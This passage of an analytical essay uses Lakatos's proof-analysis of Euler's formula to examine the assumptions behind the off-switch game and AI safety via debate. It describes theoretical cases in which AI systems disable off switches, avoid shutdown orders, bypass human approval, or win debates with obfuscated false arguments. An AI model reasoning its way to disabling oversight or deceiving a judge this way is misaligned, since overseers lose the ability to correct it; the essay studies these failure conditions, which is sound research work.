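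Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory, and most of the table's entries are judgements about what would probably happen, not experimental results. The table is also inconsistent with the text in places. In the table, amplification has no problem with deception or collusion, but in the text Dung and Mai write that the AI systems working on different parts of a task might be prone to both. Combining debate with representation engineering would leave a problem unsolved, because according to the table both techniques may fail if good behaviour in training generalises badly. It also isn't known whether the two are compatible, because nobody has yet shown that debate works as part of training a leading model.

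Cost also differs from the other conditions. If debate catches the deception that representation engineering misses, using both is safer than using either alone. But if amplification is too expensive to use, adding a cheap technique only raises the total cost, and developers under pressure may drop amplification first.

Overman and Bayati's group of overseers applies the same policy on a small scale and shows how shared weaknesses can undermine it. Their penalty sums the differences between each overseer's scores for an action and for the cautious alternative. If ten overseers all miss the same security hole, each may give the two options the same score, making the penalty zero. Ten copies of one model would be cheap to run but would probably miss the same things.

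Dung and Mai's figure of 10⁻¹⁰ also assumes that failures happen by chance. Such a number is irrelevant under Christiano's worst-case standard. For a system that doesn't search very hard, that standard is probably too strict, and several different safeguards are much better than one. But if a system is looking for a plan that gets past all ten safeguards, we learn very little from the chance that a random plan would do so. The risk then depends on whether such a plan exists and whether the system can find it.

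## Turning the failed step into a condition in the off-switch argument

Beta can retreat to convex polyhedra without knowing why the proof fails elsewhere. In lemma-incorporation, the Teacher turns the failed lemma into a condition of the conjecture.

### Two conditions for Euler's formula

The Teacher accepts the picture-frame as a counterexample to both the formula and the proof's first lemma. So he calls a polyhedron *simple* if its surface can be stretched flat after one face is removed, and claims only that V − E + F = 2 for simple polyhedra. The nested cubes, the joined tetrahedra and the urchin aren't simple either, so the condition excludes those counterexamples too.

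Alpha then produces the crested cube, for which V − E + F is 3. It would inflate into a ball, so it is simple, and the improved conjecture is false too. The Teacher replies that Alpha has refuted the conjecture but not the method of improving it, and he goes back to the proof to look for another false lemma.

Beta finds that the failed step is the second lemma, according to which every new diagonal splits a face in two. The visible part of the larger cube's top face is a ring around the small cube. One cut across a ring leaves it in one piece, so splitting it in two takes a second cut.

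The proof also shows how far off the formula is. Removing the bottom face and flattening the rest gives a count of 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The first line across the ring adds an edge but no face, which lowers the count to 1. Every later step works as before, so the count stays at 1 until the last triangle. The flat network therefore started at 2 instead of 1, and the solid at 3 instead of 2.

This also explains why a picture-frame without lines at its corners satisfies the formula despite its hole. The hole lowers the value by 2, but the frame's two ring-shaped faces each raise it by 1.

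Beta expects the Teacher to restrict the theorem to simple polyhedra with triangular faces. That would exclude the cube. The Teacher points out that the crested cube didn't refute "all faces are triangles", which the proof never claimed. It refuted "a diagonal cuts any face into two pieces". He calls the faces for which this is true *simply-connected*, and his theorem becomes:

For a simple polyhedron with simply-connected faces, V − E + F = 2.

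The Teacher blames Beta's mistake on exception-barring. Beta only wants a domain in which all the lemmas hold, so he never has to say which one failed. The Teacher has to identify the failed lemma because he makes it a condition of the theorem. Lakatos calls this careful inspection *proof-analysis*. Both of the Teacher's conditions come from the proof, whereas Beta's convexity condition didn't, and the Teacher's theorem covers many of the dented solids that Beta had excluded.

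Mathematicians were slow to do this with the crested cube. Ludwig Matthiessen complained in 1863 that his college notebook recorded a similar solid only as an oddity. As late as 1960, Hugo Steinhaus stated that the formula holds for a globe divided into countries, whatever the political situation. But it fails when one country completely surrounds another, because the surrounding country is a ring-shaped face. Lakatos gave West Berlin and San Marino as counterexamples.

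### Which lemmas to include

Delta, now a convert to the Teacher's method, asks why the Teacher doesn't also turn the third lemma into a condition. Delta says that if the Teacher took the method seriously, he would have made every lemma a condition at once instead of waiting for counterexamples.

Alpha thinks this is utopian, because the proof uses far more than three lemmas. It also relies on 1 + 1 being 2 and on triangles having three edges, and nobody wants those in the theorem. He would include only lemmas that somebody has refuted. Gamma objects that this makes the theorem depend on which counterexamples people happen to have found. He would include any lemma that isn't obviously true.

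Gamma also suspects that the conditions overlap. If a polyhedron is simple, perhaps one can always find a suitable order for removing the triangles, and then the first lemma makes the third unnecessary. Another pupil, Epsilon, can prove this (Lakatos credits the proof to H. Reichardt in 1941). But Alpha notices that Epsilon's proof will have lemmas of its own, and asks whether those should become conditions too. Kappa concludes that proving is a game people stop when they get tired. Epsilon answers that one can stop at lemmas that are trivially true.

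The class settles for two conditions, and Alpha declares the method flawless. Neither Alpha's rule nor Gamma's deserves that much confidence. Alpha's rule keeps the theorem short, but protects it only against counterexamples that somebody has already found. Gamma's can also protect it against counterexamples nobody has found yet, but it depends on which lemmas people find obvious, and Cauchy seems to have found all three obvious.

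### A robot with an off switch

A system with a goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He and three colleagues at Berkeley proposed a way to remove this reason without telling the system to value obedience. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the system's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is.

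In its simplest form, the conjecture is that an AI uncertain about human preferences will let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claimed this only under certain conditions, but the reasons for those conditions are easier to see when the conjecture is first stated without them.

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. If *U* is negative, the action would do harm. The robot has three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*.

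Suppose the human is rational and allows the action exactly when *U* is positive. Waiting then gives *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, which one can write as max(*U*, 0). Whatever *U* is, this is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average, where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do without the human. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

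For example, suppose that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| The robot's choice | If *U* = +10 | If *U* = −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A robot that had to decide alone would act, because the expected value of acting is 2 and the value of not acting is 0. Waiting for the human is worth 4 more than acting, since the human will stop the action in the cases where it would do harm. Waiting can't make the robot's decision worse, and it may prevent a mistake.

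The argument works only if the human's choice depends on *U*. If a lightning strike might switch the robot off, the robot learns nothing about *U* from the strike and has good reason to install a lightning rod.

The proof relies on several lemmas: the robot really aims at the human's good, its beliefs are correct, and the human allows the action exactly when *U* is positive. Most of these lemmas now have known counterexamples, some of which appeared in the original paper.

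### A human who makes mistakes

Let the human choose wrongly with probability *p*. If the action is good, she allows it with probability 1 − *p*, which contributes 6(1 − *p*) to the average. If it is bad, she lets it through with probability *p*, which contributes −4*p*. So waiting is worth:

6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 6 − 10*p*

Acting at once is still worth 2, so the robot waits only if *p* is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot defers to people only if it thinks they make fewer mistakes than it would make alone. As it learns more about what people want, they therefore have to be more reliable for it to keep deferring to them. If it becomes 90% sure that the action is good, it defers only to someone whose error rate is below 10%, and at 99% the limit is 1%.

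Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car may be somewhat unsure of its driving, but giving the toddler an off switch wouldn't help. This is a counterexample to the conjecture and to the lemma about the human's choice, but it hardly shows that the car is unsafe, since most parents would want the car to ignore the toddler.

They also studied a more realistic person, who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is:

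Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as *U* rises, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions follow *U*, which is larger when the robot is less certain. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). They considered the bell curve and the original model of mistakes unrealistic.

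Developers might try to solve the problem by making the robot more doubtful than the evidence justifies. Suppose a good action gains 10 points and a bad one loses 10, the action is good with probability 0.9, and the human errs 30% of the time. Acting is worth 8 and waiting for the human is worth 9 − 3 = 6. A robot programmed to think the odds are even will wait, and lose 2 points on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such losses grow faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. They advise representing the uncertainty accurately, because overconfident systems are hard to correct and underconfident ones aren't much use.

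The first repair is to require a human who errs rarely enough. Wording the condition as "rarely enough that waiting is better" nearly repeats the conclusion, which was Kappa's complaint about the Teacher's lemma on the order of triangles. It is better to state the condition as an error rate, which someone can measure.

However, the robot's behaviour depends on the error rate it *believes* the human has. If she actually errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 5.5. But if the robot believes she errs 45% of the time, it will value waiting at 1.5 and disable the switch.

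### A robot with the wrong prior

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the robot's beliefs are wrong from the start. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the broader theory behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot learns a person's goals while it helps her. An AI system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, including shutdown.

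In Carey's example, a system can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ represents a fact about the human's preferences. The risky path is therefore worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. In 10% of cases, though, a programmer has made a sign error, and the system treats the risky path's value as 2 + 52θ.

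The faulty system is still uncertain about the human's preferences, but it assigns the risky path a value of either 2 or 54, both higher than the value of the safe path. It may learn something about θ if the human tells it to shut down, but nothing it could learn would change which path it ranks higher. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2 in this game, the human does worse on average than if she had never switched the system on.

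Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem remains true because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about *U* are correct. Carey objects that people want an off switch precisely for cases in which assumptions like this one fail. If programmers could guarantee a faultless prior, they would have much less need to switch the system off.

Carey tried several repairs. One is a built-in rule that the system must shut down when told to. This fixes the example, but the faulty system will then avoid situations in which anyone can give the order, if it can. Rewarding the system heavily for shutting down makes it shut down when nothing is wrong. This breaks one of the usual requirements, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates as a requirement that the system neither block the shutdown mechanism nor force its use. Another repair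 compensates the system for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the system slightly worse off, but fails if avoidance brings a tiny benefit, such as spare parts from the switch.

Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a test for bad models. The robot obeys for a while and checks whether it can predict the human's orders. If it can't, it obeys permanently. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and performs the bad one whenever it means to do either. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test and goes on to do the wrong thing. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never obey an order to shut down.

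His own suggestion was to depend on fewer things being right. He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, attached to a system that would have no incentive to remove it even if much of the rest of the system were faulty. He thought it feasible to describe such a system within the same theory but didn't construct one.

### A human who knows less than the robot

The lemma about the human's choice combines two assumptions, that she judges well and that she knows enough to judge. The toddler is a counterexample to the first. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the second, in which the human is perfectly rational and the robot's goal is exactly right.

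A person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is of the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

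If the assistant always asks, the human can decide only by her version. The average payoff is −1 on 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on 2.0, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Her answers stay the same, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, so the best policy bypasses her half the time.

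The repair is to require that the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if she does, there is always a best policy in which the assistant asks every time. She can still lack information that the assistant also lacks.

Moving towards this condition can make the assistant ask less. In a variant of the game there are three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is always to ask. When she sees the whole number, its best policy is to run one kind of code without asking. Letting the assistant send her short messages can also make it ask less. In one construction, adding a single possible message turns an assistant that always asks into one that hardly ever does. Always asking is again a best policy only if the assistant can tell her everything it has seen.

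The reason is that asking conveys information. If the assistant asks only about modern code, she can infer from the question which kind it has. When either of them learns something new, the most useful way to divide the cases may change, and the new division may involve fewer questions.

The policy with fewer questions gives the human a better average result, so one could say that asking less does no harm. Garber and colleagues reply that the numbers may not capture everything she cares about. This seems fair, because people mainly want an off switch in case the numbers are wrong.

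In a more recent example, the human does suffer. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she values it at:

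0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

She would therefore approve if the robot asked. Since the robot expects this and asking costs 100, it doesn't ask, and the load will probably fall. If both understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, the question alone would make her stop the robot.

Tong shows that the problem can shrink over repeated rounds, as the operator learns from accidents and from the robot's questions. The example also depends on the robot having only two choices, to act or to ask, whereas the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper could also switch itself off.

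### The theorem with its conditions

Two further assumptions come from the off-switch paper and the work that followed it. The first is that asking reduces utility only slightly. In the example with +10 and −10, if asking reduces utility by more than 4, it isn't worthwhile even if the human never errs. The second is that the human is the only source of the information. If the robot could disable the switch, find out *U* in some other way, and then decide, its expected utility would be 6, compared with 6 − 10*p* for waiting, so this would be better than asking anyone who ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out this limitation in their conclusion.

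*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) adds two more reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. In the original argument, the human's decision is free information, which ordinary maximisers of expected utility never refuse. But some other rules for making risky decisions allow an agent to refuse it.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot sometimes can't identify a person's goal by watching her, even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose she is equally likely to have either of two goals, and one action is the only good choice for the first goal but one of three equally good choices for the second. If she takes that action, the robot's confidence in the first goal rises from 50% to 75%, and analyzing the same action further can't raise it.

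Together these results suggest a theorem that an AI facing a single decision will let a person switch it off if every condition in the table holds. The conditions come from results about different games, so this statement is closer to a summary of the conditions found so far than to a theorem anyone has proved in this form.

| Condition | Counterexample | Could a developer verify it? |
|---|---|---|
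| The AI aims at what is good for the person | A system that has acquired another goal in training | Not directly, for a trained network |
| It thinks the action might help and might harm | A robot that is certain | Yes, if it states its probabilities and acts on them |
| Its beliefs about her preferences and reliability are correct | Carey's sign error | One can find errors but not show that none remain |
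| She errs rarely enough | The toddler | Yes, for familiar decisions with known answers |
| She knows everything relevant that it knows | The file deletion game | Only for fairly simple systems |
| Asking is cheap | An operator who is too busy | Yes |
| It has no other way to learn the same thing | A robot that disables the switch and investigates | Only if it is well isolated |
| It values information | An agent that refuses free advice | Yes, if its designers chose the decision rule |

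Correct beliefs are the hardest condition to verify, and a bigger worry than the conditions a developer could check most easily, such as how burdensome it is to ask. Carey argues that an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that no computer could do the necessary calculations. Real systems would use approximations, each of which might contain a mistake. It is also impossible in principle to work out both what people want and how rational they are from their behaviour alone, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions in a similar survey of the conditions. If somebody presses the switch, the robot needs some prior assumption to tell whether the action was bad or she made a mistake.

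The problem with the condition about knowledge is instead that developers often don't want it to hold. A warehouse robot with good sensors is useful because it notices things the operator doesn't.

The pupils' rules for including lemmas would have led to different theorems. By Alpha's rule, correct beliefs became a condition in 2017, when Carey published his counterexample. By Gamma's rule, they should have been a condition already, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed wrong models as a subject for future work. Gamma's rule might still have missed the condition about knowledge. "The Off-Switch Game" (2016) observes that the human and the robot may have different information, but its example is a robot that lacks something the human knows.

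### Comparing schemes by their assumptions

If every alignment scheme came with a list like this, researchers could compare the lists. One proposal is a table with a row for each scheme and a column for each assumption. Researchers would rank the schemes by how well supported their assumptions are, and make progress by replacing sweeping assumptions with better supported ones. They might start with a broad assumption, such as "a model trained only to predict data never behaves strategically", work out what follows from it, and then look for a weaker assumption that is enough. Some would like to write the arguments in a formal language so that a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof, could confirm that nothing is missing.

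Dung and Mai's table of conditions that defeat several techniques at once is already something like this. The off-switch argument shows why such a table would be useful and why the ranking would be difficult.

We learn very little from counting the assumptions. "Its beliefs are correct" is one line in the table above, but someone could split it into a hundred, just as Alpha could add that 1 + 1 = 2. Two schemes are easy to compare only if one needs everything the other needs and more, which is rare. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), for example, an AI also chooses between acting and asking, but it asks because it has learned that asking brings more reward when the risks are high, not because it is unsure what people want. This argument doesn't need the second condition in the table, but it does need the learned rewards to be right. The table doesn't show which of these assumptions is safer,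 so deciding that takes judgement.

Assumptions also differ in how much damage they do when they are slightly wrong. If the human's error rate is 41% when the limit is 40%, the robot disables its switch, but waiting would have been worth 1.9 instead of 2, so the human loses nothing in that one decision. In Carey's game, a single wrong sign causes a loss of 50. A useful table would therefore record both how likely each assumption is to fail and how much damage its failure does.

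A proof assistant can check that the conclusion follows from the premises, and it would reject a proof with a missing step. But it accepts whatever premises people give it, and it can't check whether the formal statement means what they intended. If someone typed 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ, every step of the proof could still be valid.

A table also cannot include assumptions that nobody has noticed. Soon after Alpha calls the method flawless, Gamma announces that his cylinder satisfies both agreed conditions and still violates the formula.

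## Finding the unstated assumption in AI safety via debate

Gamma's cylinder has three faces: a top, a bottom and a curved side, which the class calls the jacket. It has two circular edges and no vertices:

0 − 2 + 3 = 1

Unlike the nested cubes, the picture-frame and the crested cube, it seems to leave the Teacher no failed lemma to turn into a condition.

### A counterexample that breaks no lemma

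Alpha first says that the cylinder was a joke and that no serious mathematician would call it a polyhedron. Gamma asks why Alpha never said this about the urchin, which is just as strange. Gamma's explanation is that Alpha welcomed refutations when he was attacking the formula, but is now defending a theorem. Delta points out that Alpha has become a monster-barrer and asks whether he is embarrassed. Alpha admits that he is, and the class checks the two conditions.

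The cylinder is simple because, if Gamma removes its bottom, the rest flattens into a disc with a ring around it. Its faces also count as simply-connected, which requires every diagonal to cut its face in two. A diagonal joins two vertices, and the cylinder has no vertices, so the requirement holds in the same way that someone without children can truthfully say all their children are asleep.

Alpha had not thought that a counterexample could be global without also being local. He rereads the proof and finds two unstated assumptions. One is that the network stays in one piece whichever face is removed, but removing the cylinder's jacket leaves two separate discs. The other is that diagonals can divide every face into triangles. The proof needs the second assumption because it shows that the count must be 1 by removing triangles, which the class can never draw on the cylinder. Without its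 bottom, the cylinder has a count of 0 − 2 + 2 = 0. If someone draws a line down the jacket with a vertex at each end, the solid has 2 vertices, 3 edges and 3 faces, and the formula holds again.

### Did Alpha make the lemmas up?

The pupil Theta remembers that Alpha used to ridicule Delta for producing a new "hidden" clause in his definitions after every refutation. Alpha is now producing hidden clauses in his lemmas, and neither Theta nor Kappa can see the difference.

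Alpha replies that the lemmas were in the proof all along, and that leaving out what everyone knows is sensible shorthand. Gamma objects that Alpha couldn't have imagined either assumption was false before the cylinder came up, and accuses him of rewriting history. Lakatos gives examples of historians and mathematicians doing the same. In 1869 J. C. Becker pointed out that Cauchy had silently assumed that all polyhedra are simple, and called this an error. Ernst Steinitz later insisted that everyone must have noticed that the theorem isn't true in general. Henri Poincaré credited Euler with a proof for convex polyhedra, although Euler had claimed the result for all polyhedra.

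The Teacher thinks Alpha was right to look for a missing lemma. Alpha's mistake was to believe that the first list was complete, and then to hide that it wasn't. Gamma's remedy is to accept the cylinder as a genuine counterexample, state the lemma it refutes and add that lemma to the theorem as a condition. Once the missing lemma is on the list, the cylinder is an ordinary counterexample that refutes both the theorem (global) and a lemma (local). So whether a counterexample refutes a lemma depends on how much of the proof someone has written down.

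This deals with the dishonesty but not with the suspicion that one can always invent *some* lemma. Gamma would accept any lemma that the cylinder refutes. The pupil Lambda objects that "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then qualify, although it excludes the cube, which has 12, as well as the cylinder. Lambda requires the new lemma to come from the thought-experiment itself. Gamma complains that this makes mathematics depend on psychology, but Lambda seems to be right, because one can check whether a proof uses an assumption. Cauchy's argument breaks down if the network falls apart, but no step in it depends on there being at least 17 edges.

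Alpha's last complaint is that the theorem will keep getting longer as people think of stranger solids. In the 1962 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the definition of an ordinary polyhedron takes up 45 lines. Gamma answers that the refutations may stop one day, but nobody will know when they have.

### Two systems and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game before a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

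"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears every consideration for and against each place, because a debate follows a single line of argument. If each side always makes its best move, the result of that line is evidence about all the others. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

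Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the question. A problem is in *P* if a computer can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question of length *n* = 100, a polynomial such as *n*² gives 10,000 steps, while the exponential 2ⁿ gives about 10³⁰. A problem is in *NP* if a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence. For example, a large sudoku may be hard to solve, but a completed grid is quick to check. *PSPACE* contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a length-limited game of Go if both players are perfect. Most researchers believe that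 each class is larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

Now let the judge be any polynomial-time procedure. If it answers questions alone, it can handle problems in P. If one system supplies an answer with evidence for the judge to check, this extends to NP. If two systems argue for a polynomial number of turns, Alice wins when there is an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, there is a further statement, and so on, that ends with the judge, *H*, saying yes:

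∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … *H*(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Questions of this form cover all of PSPACE. The theorem is that for any PSPACE problem, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate gives the right answer.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are only 6. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 7, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong number, and they repeat the process on that half.

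| Range in dispute | Alice's number | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. About 1,000 halvings would be enough for a range up to a 300-digit number, although nobody could examine every number in that range.

Bob has a much harder job than the judge. He must know which half contains the lie, and if the range is enormous, that may mean counting its primes. The theorem makes this possible by assuming that both systems have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the complexity results "analogies only". Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits and a judge program that saw only six pixels. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but a flaw in a claim about a small image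 isn't hard to find.

### The flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem that can arise when the debaters are limited. In debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often give an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

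Suppose Alice gives a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion. One step is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob is sure the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because he has worked out the answer another way. As far as he can tell, each step has a one in a thousand chance of being the false one. If the judge has time to check ten steps, the judge has a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

In another debate, Alice's 1,000 steps are all true, and Bob lies by saying there must be a mistake somewhere but he can't tell where. The judge checks ten steps and finds nothing wrong, which is also what happens 99% of the time in the debate where Alice's conclusion is false. A judge who trusts Alice when she is right will therefore nearly always trust her when she is wrong.

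An AI system could check 1,000 easy steps by itself. But if each step rests on 1,000 others, and each of those on 1,000 more, there are a billion steps at the lowest level. Debate was supposed to make checking them all unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but a dishonest debater could still claim that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, and a debater who could always say which would be able to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, since anyone familiar with the subject knows that factoring is hard and would expect the flaw to be hard to find. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they saw no reliable way to tell dishonest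 arguments from honest ones.

Honest arguments were fragile too. Two of them already had about 30 steps each when less than half of the argument was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure that all of them are correct.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time work, we can trust only their answers to problems in the complexity class *MA*. This class is roughly NP with a checker that may toss coins and occasionally make mistakes, so debate loses most of its advantage over a single system with good evidence.

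### The hidden lemma

The theorem of 2018 is still true. What failed is the hope that training two real systems to debate would lead to true answers. One can reconstruct the argument for that hope with three lemmas:

1. The judge can settle a single simple step correctly.
2. If the conclusion is false, at least one step is false.
3. Against any false argument, there is a series of challenges that leads the judge to a false step.

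All three hold for RSA-2048. Bob has a winning series of challenges, which leads to one of the two prime factors, but he can't work out which challenges to make. The hidden lemma is that the honest side can find the flaw with a feasible amount of computation.

The unstated assumption in "AI safety via debate" was in the step from the theorem to its use in training, though it wasn't completely hidden. Irving and colleagues said that their debaters had unlimited computing power, and they described the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical one. If we add that claim to the list of lemmas, an obfuscated argument is a plain counterexample to it. As Gamma says, the type of counterexample depends on the list. Barnes and Christiano write that nobody expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. They had hoped that a system's own way of representing a problem would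 guide it to the right part of an argument, but came to see this as too optimistic.

Irving and others had also mentioned the general problem some years earlier. Barnes and Christiano claim only to have noticed how easily it comes up in ordinary debates. Lambda remarks that people soon stop suspecting a lemma if no counterexample turns up, and something like this may have happened here.

Theta's charge would be fair if supporters of debate explained away every wrong answer by saying that the honest side must have been unable to find the flaw. "Debate works when the honest side can win" would then be as safe from counterexamples, and as useless, as Alpha's Perfect Definition. The condition is useful only if somebody can check it without first knowing who was right. Two later protocols try to provide such a condition.

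### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which Bob can feasibly check every step of Alice's argument. In the simplest one, Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob reads it and names one bad step, and the human judge checks only that step. Bob's work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the argument, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

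Alice can't use the RSA trick here, because she would have to write out a separate check for every possible factor, and there are far too many.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, there must be a complete written argument of polynomial length that a person could in principle check step by step. Second, both systems must predict accurately what a person would say about any step, because Bob can't ask a human about all of them. Third, when human answers vary, small errors in predicting their probabilities must not add up over a long argument. For example, Alice might exclude a study from a review of research on caffeine and learning, and predict that three quarters of raters would agree that the study is flawed. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge compares it with the answers of a sample of raters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that if no answer's probability changes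 by more than δ, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than *K*δ, for some modest number *K*.

The number of human answers needed grows with *K*². For a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right, *K* is about 1,000, so the requirement excludes much of what it was meant to help with. Even a constant number of answers can be large. With *K* = 1, the protocol as written takes about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. People writing proofs like this rarely try to keep such numbers small, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

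The main limitation is the first assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a powerful system may reach conclusions for which no written argument of reasonable length exists, and they leave this problem of obfuscated arguments open. Even where a full argument exists, writing it out may take a lot of work. For example, a programmer would have to document why every piece of a large program works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

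### Asking Bob for probabilities instead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore only part of an argument, but changes Bob's job. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely the various combinations of true and false subclaims are, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

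In each round, a random draw tests whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his previous ones. Alice gains points if she correctly predicted the direction of his error, and each round is worth more points than the one before. In the final round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

In the example with 1,000 steps and one flaw, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Alice has to pick a step on which he is wrong. Almost any step she picks is true, and Bob has given it a 99.9% probability of being true. He is then wrong by only 0.001 and she gains almost nothing, so he beats a false argument without finding the flaw.

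He could give the same answer when all 1,000 steps are true. Alice would know that he was wrong, but each of his probabilities would still be off by only 0.001, and she would again gain almost nothing. To protect honest arguments, the protocol therefore needs a condition, *ρ-stability*. Take the correct answers to the subclaims and suppose that each becomes wrong with a probability of at most ε. The errors may occur together in any pattern. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε:

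Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

If one randomly chosen step in the 1,000-step chain is false, each step has a 0.001 probability of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ must be at least 1,000. By contrast, if 600 of 900 studies support a drug, about 150 of those 600, or a quarter, must be wrong to overturn the claim that most of the studies support it. The conclusion can change with certainty only if each supporting study has about a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is about 4.

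The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable way to break up the problem, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, where *d* is the number of rounds. And for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob, not much more complex than she is, who keeps her average score below about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This second part doesn't require stability, so an unstable false argument still loses on average. True arguments may also lose when they are unstable, but that is safer than letting false ones win.

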